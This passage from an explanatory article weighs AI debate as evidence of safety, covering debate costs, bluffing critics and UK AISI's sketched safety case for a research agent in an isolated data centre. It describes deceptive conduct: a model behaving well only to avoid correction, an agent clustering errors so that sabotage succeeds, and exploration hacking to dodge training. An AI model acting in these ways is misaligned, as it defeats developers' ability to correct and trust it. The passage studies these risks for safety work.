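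Running debates in the product need not add much computation. If a full debate takes four times as much as a single answer and 5% of requests trigger one, the average rises by 15%. The critic's conduct matters much more, because the judge's verdict now decides whether the user gets the answer. In the earlier example, the proposer gives 75 correct answers in 100, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Showing only accepted answers raises their accuracy from 75% to 87.5% and withholds five correct ones. Once the critic has become more persuasive, the judge accepts only 20 correct answers and two wrong ones. Accuracy among accepted answers is then 91%, but users lose 55 correct answers. That judge could still be used to train the proposer, but it would be almost useless in a product. The argument for letting the critic lie therefore holds only if the developer discards the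 critic after training.

A cooperative discussion avoids the bluffing but has limits of its own. Liu and colleagues found that on most benchmarks accuracy rose in the first rounds and then declined. Their analysis attributes this partly to agents becoming more alike as they read the same material. If the correlation between the answers of $N$ agents is $\rho$, a vote is worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

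independent agents. With five agents and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.7.

### What a safety case would require

Developers who want to use debate as evidence of safety need to keep the critic and the judge after release. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, sketched one for an agent that does research inside an AI company. The developer would have to defend four claims: that training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play, that with such play the model gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, that this fraction stays below a limit $\varepsilon$ during deployment, and that errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

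The third claim requires continued training. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the model retrains at regular intervals on the same kind of reward as before. The developer can then correct the model when its work changes, even if it behaved well in training only to avoid correction. The developer must also keep supplying critics and verdicts for as long as the model is in use.

Retraining can fix an error only after it has happened, so the sketch applies only where single mistakes do little damage. Its agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time. The agent then sends out something like a research paper, and the developer resets the data centre. A second copy of the model advises staff but cannot run code.

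The paper gets a more thorough check, in which another copy of the model trains to assess it and then debates it $n$ times. The developer uses the paper only if it passes every debate. Suppose the judge passes a sound paper with probability 0.93 and a false one with probability 0.4. If the verdicts were independent, a sound paper would pass five debates about 70% of the time and a false one 1% of the time. If a bluffing critic cut the pass rate for sound papers to 0.27, only about one in 700 would pass all five. But a judge that misses an error once may well miss it again, so the protection against false papers could be much weaker than under independence.

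The fourth claim also depends on how errors cluster across sessions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per session with an error rate of 0.1%, so it averages one bad action per session, and sabotage requires five in the same session. If errors occur independently, five or more happen in about 0.4% of sessions. A deceptive agent with the same average could take five bad actions in every fifth session and none in the others, which would make sabotage possible in 20% of sessions. UK AISI assumes that errors are as harmful as possible, so the developer would have to plan for something closer to 20%.

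Nobody is near such an error rate on difficult work. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, and even at its peak, Google DeepMind's proposer got about a quarter of its validation problems wrong. This is not an estimate of $\varepsilon$, because competition problems are not research actions, but the gap is large. UK AISI itself concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and it lists what counts as an "action" for continued training as an open question.

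Another gap is that a model could avoid certain winning moves in training so that the reward never reinforces them, a strategy known as exploration hacking. One proposed test holds the proposer fixed and keeps training the critic. If the proposer's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the original debates had not left out strong objections. But if a bluffing critic can sway the judge, the reward would fall even without new strong objections, and the test would reveal little.

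*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a finished system at deployment, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. Continued training addresses part of that criticism, but the sketch still does not apply to a public assistant, which serves many people at once, may act on the open internet and has no data centre that the developer can reset. A developer who ships the first response and stops training does not meet the third claim or, if the agent has powerful tools, the fourth.
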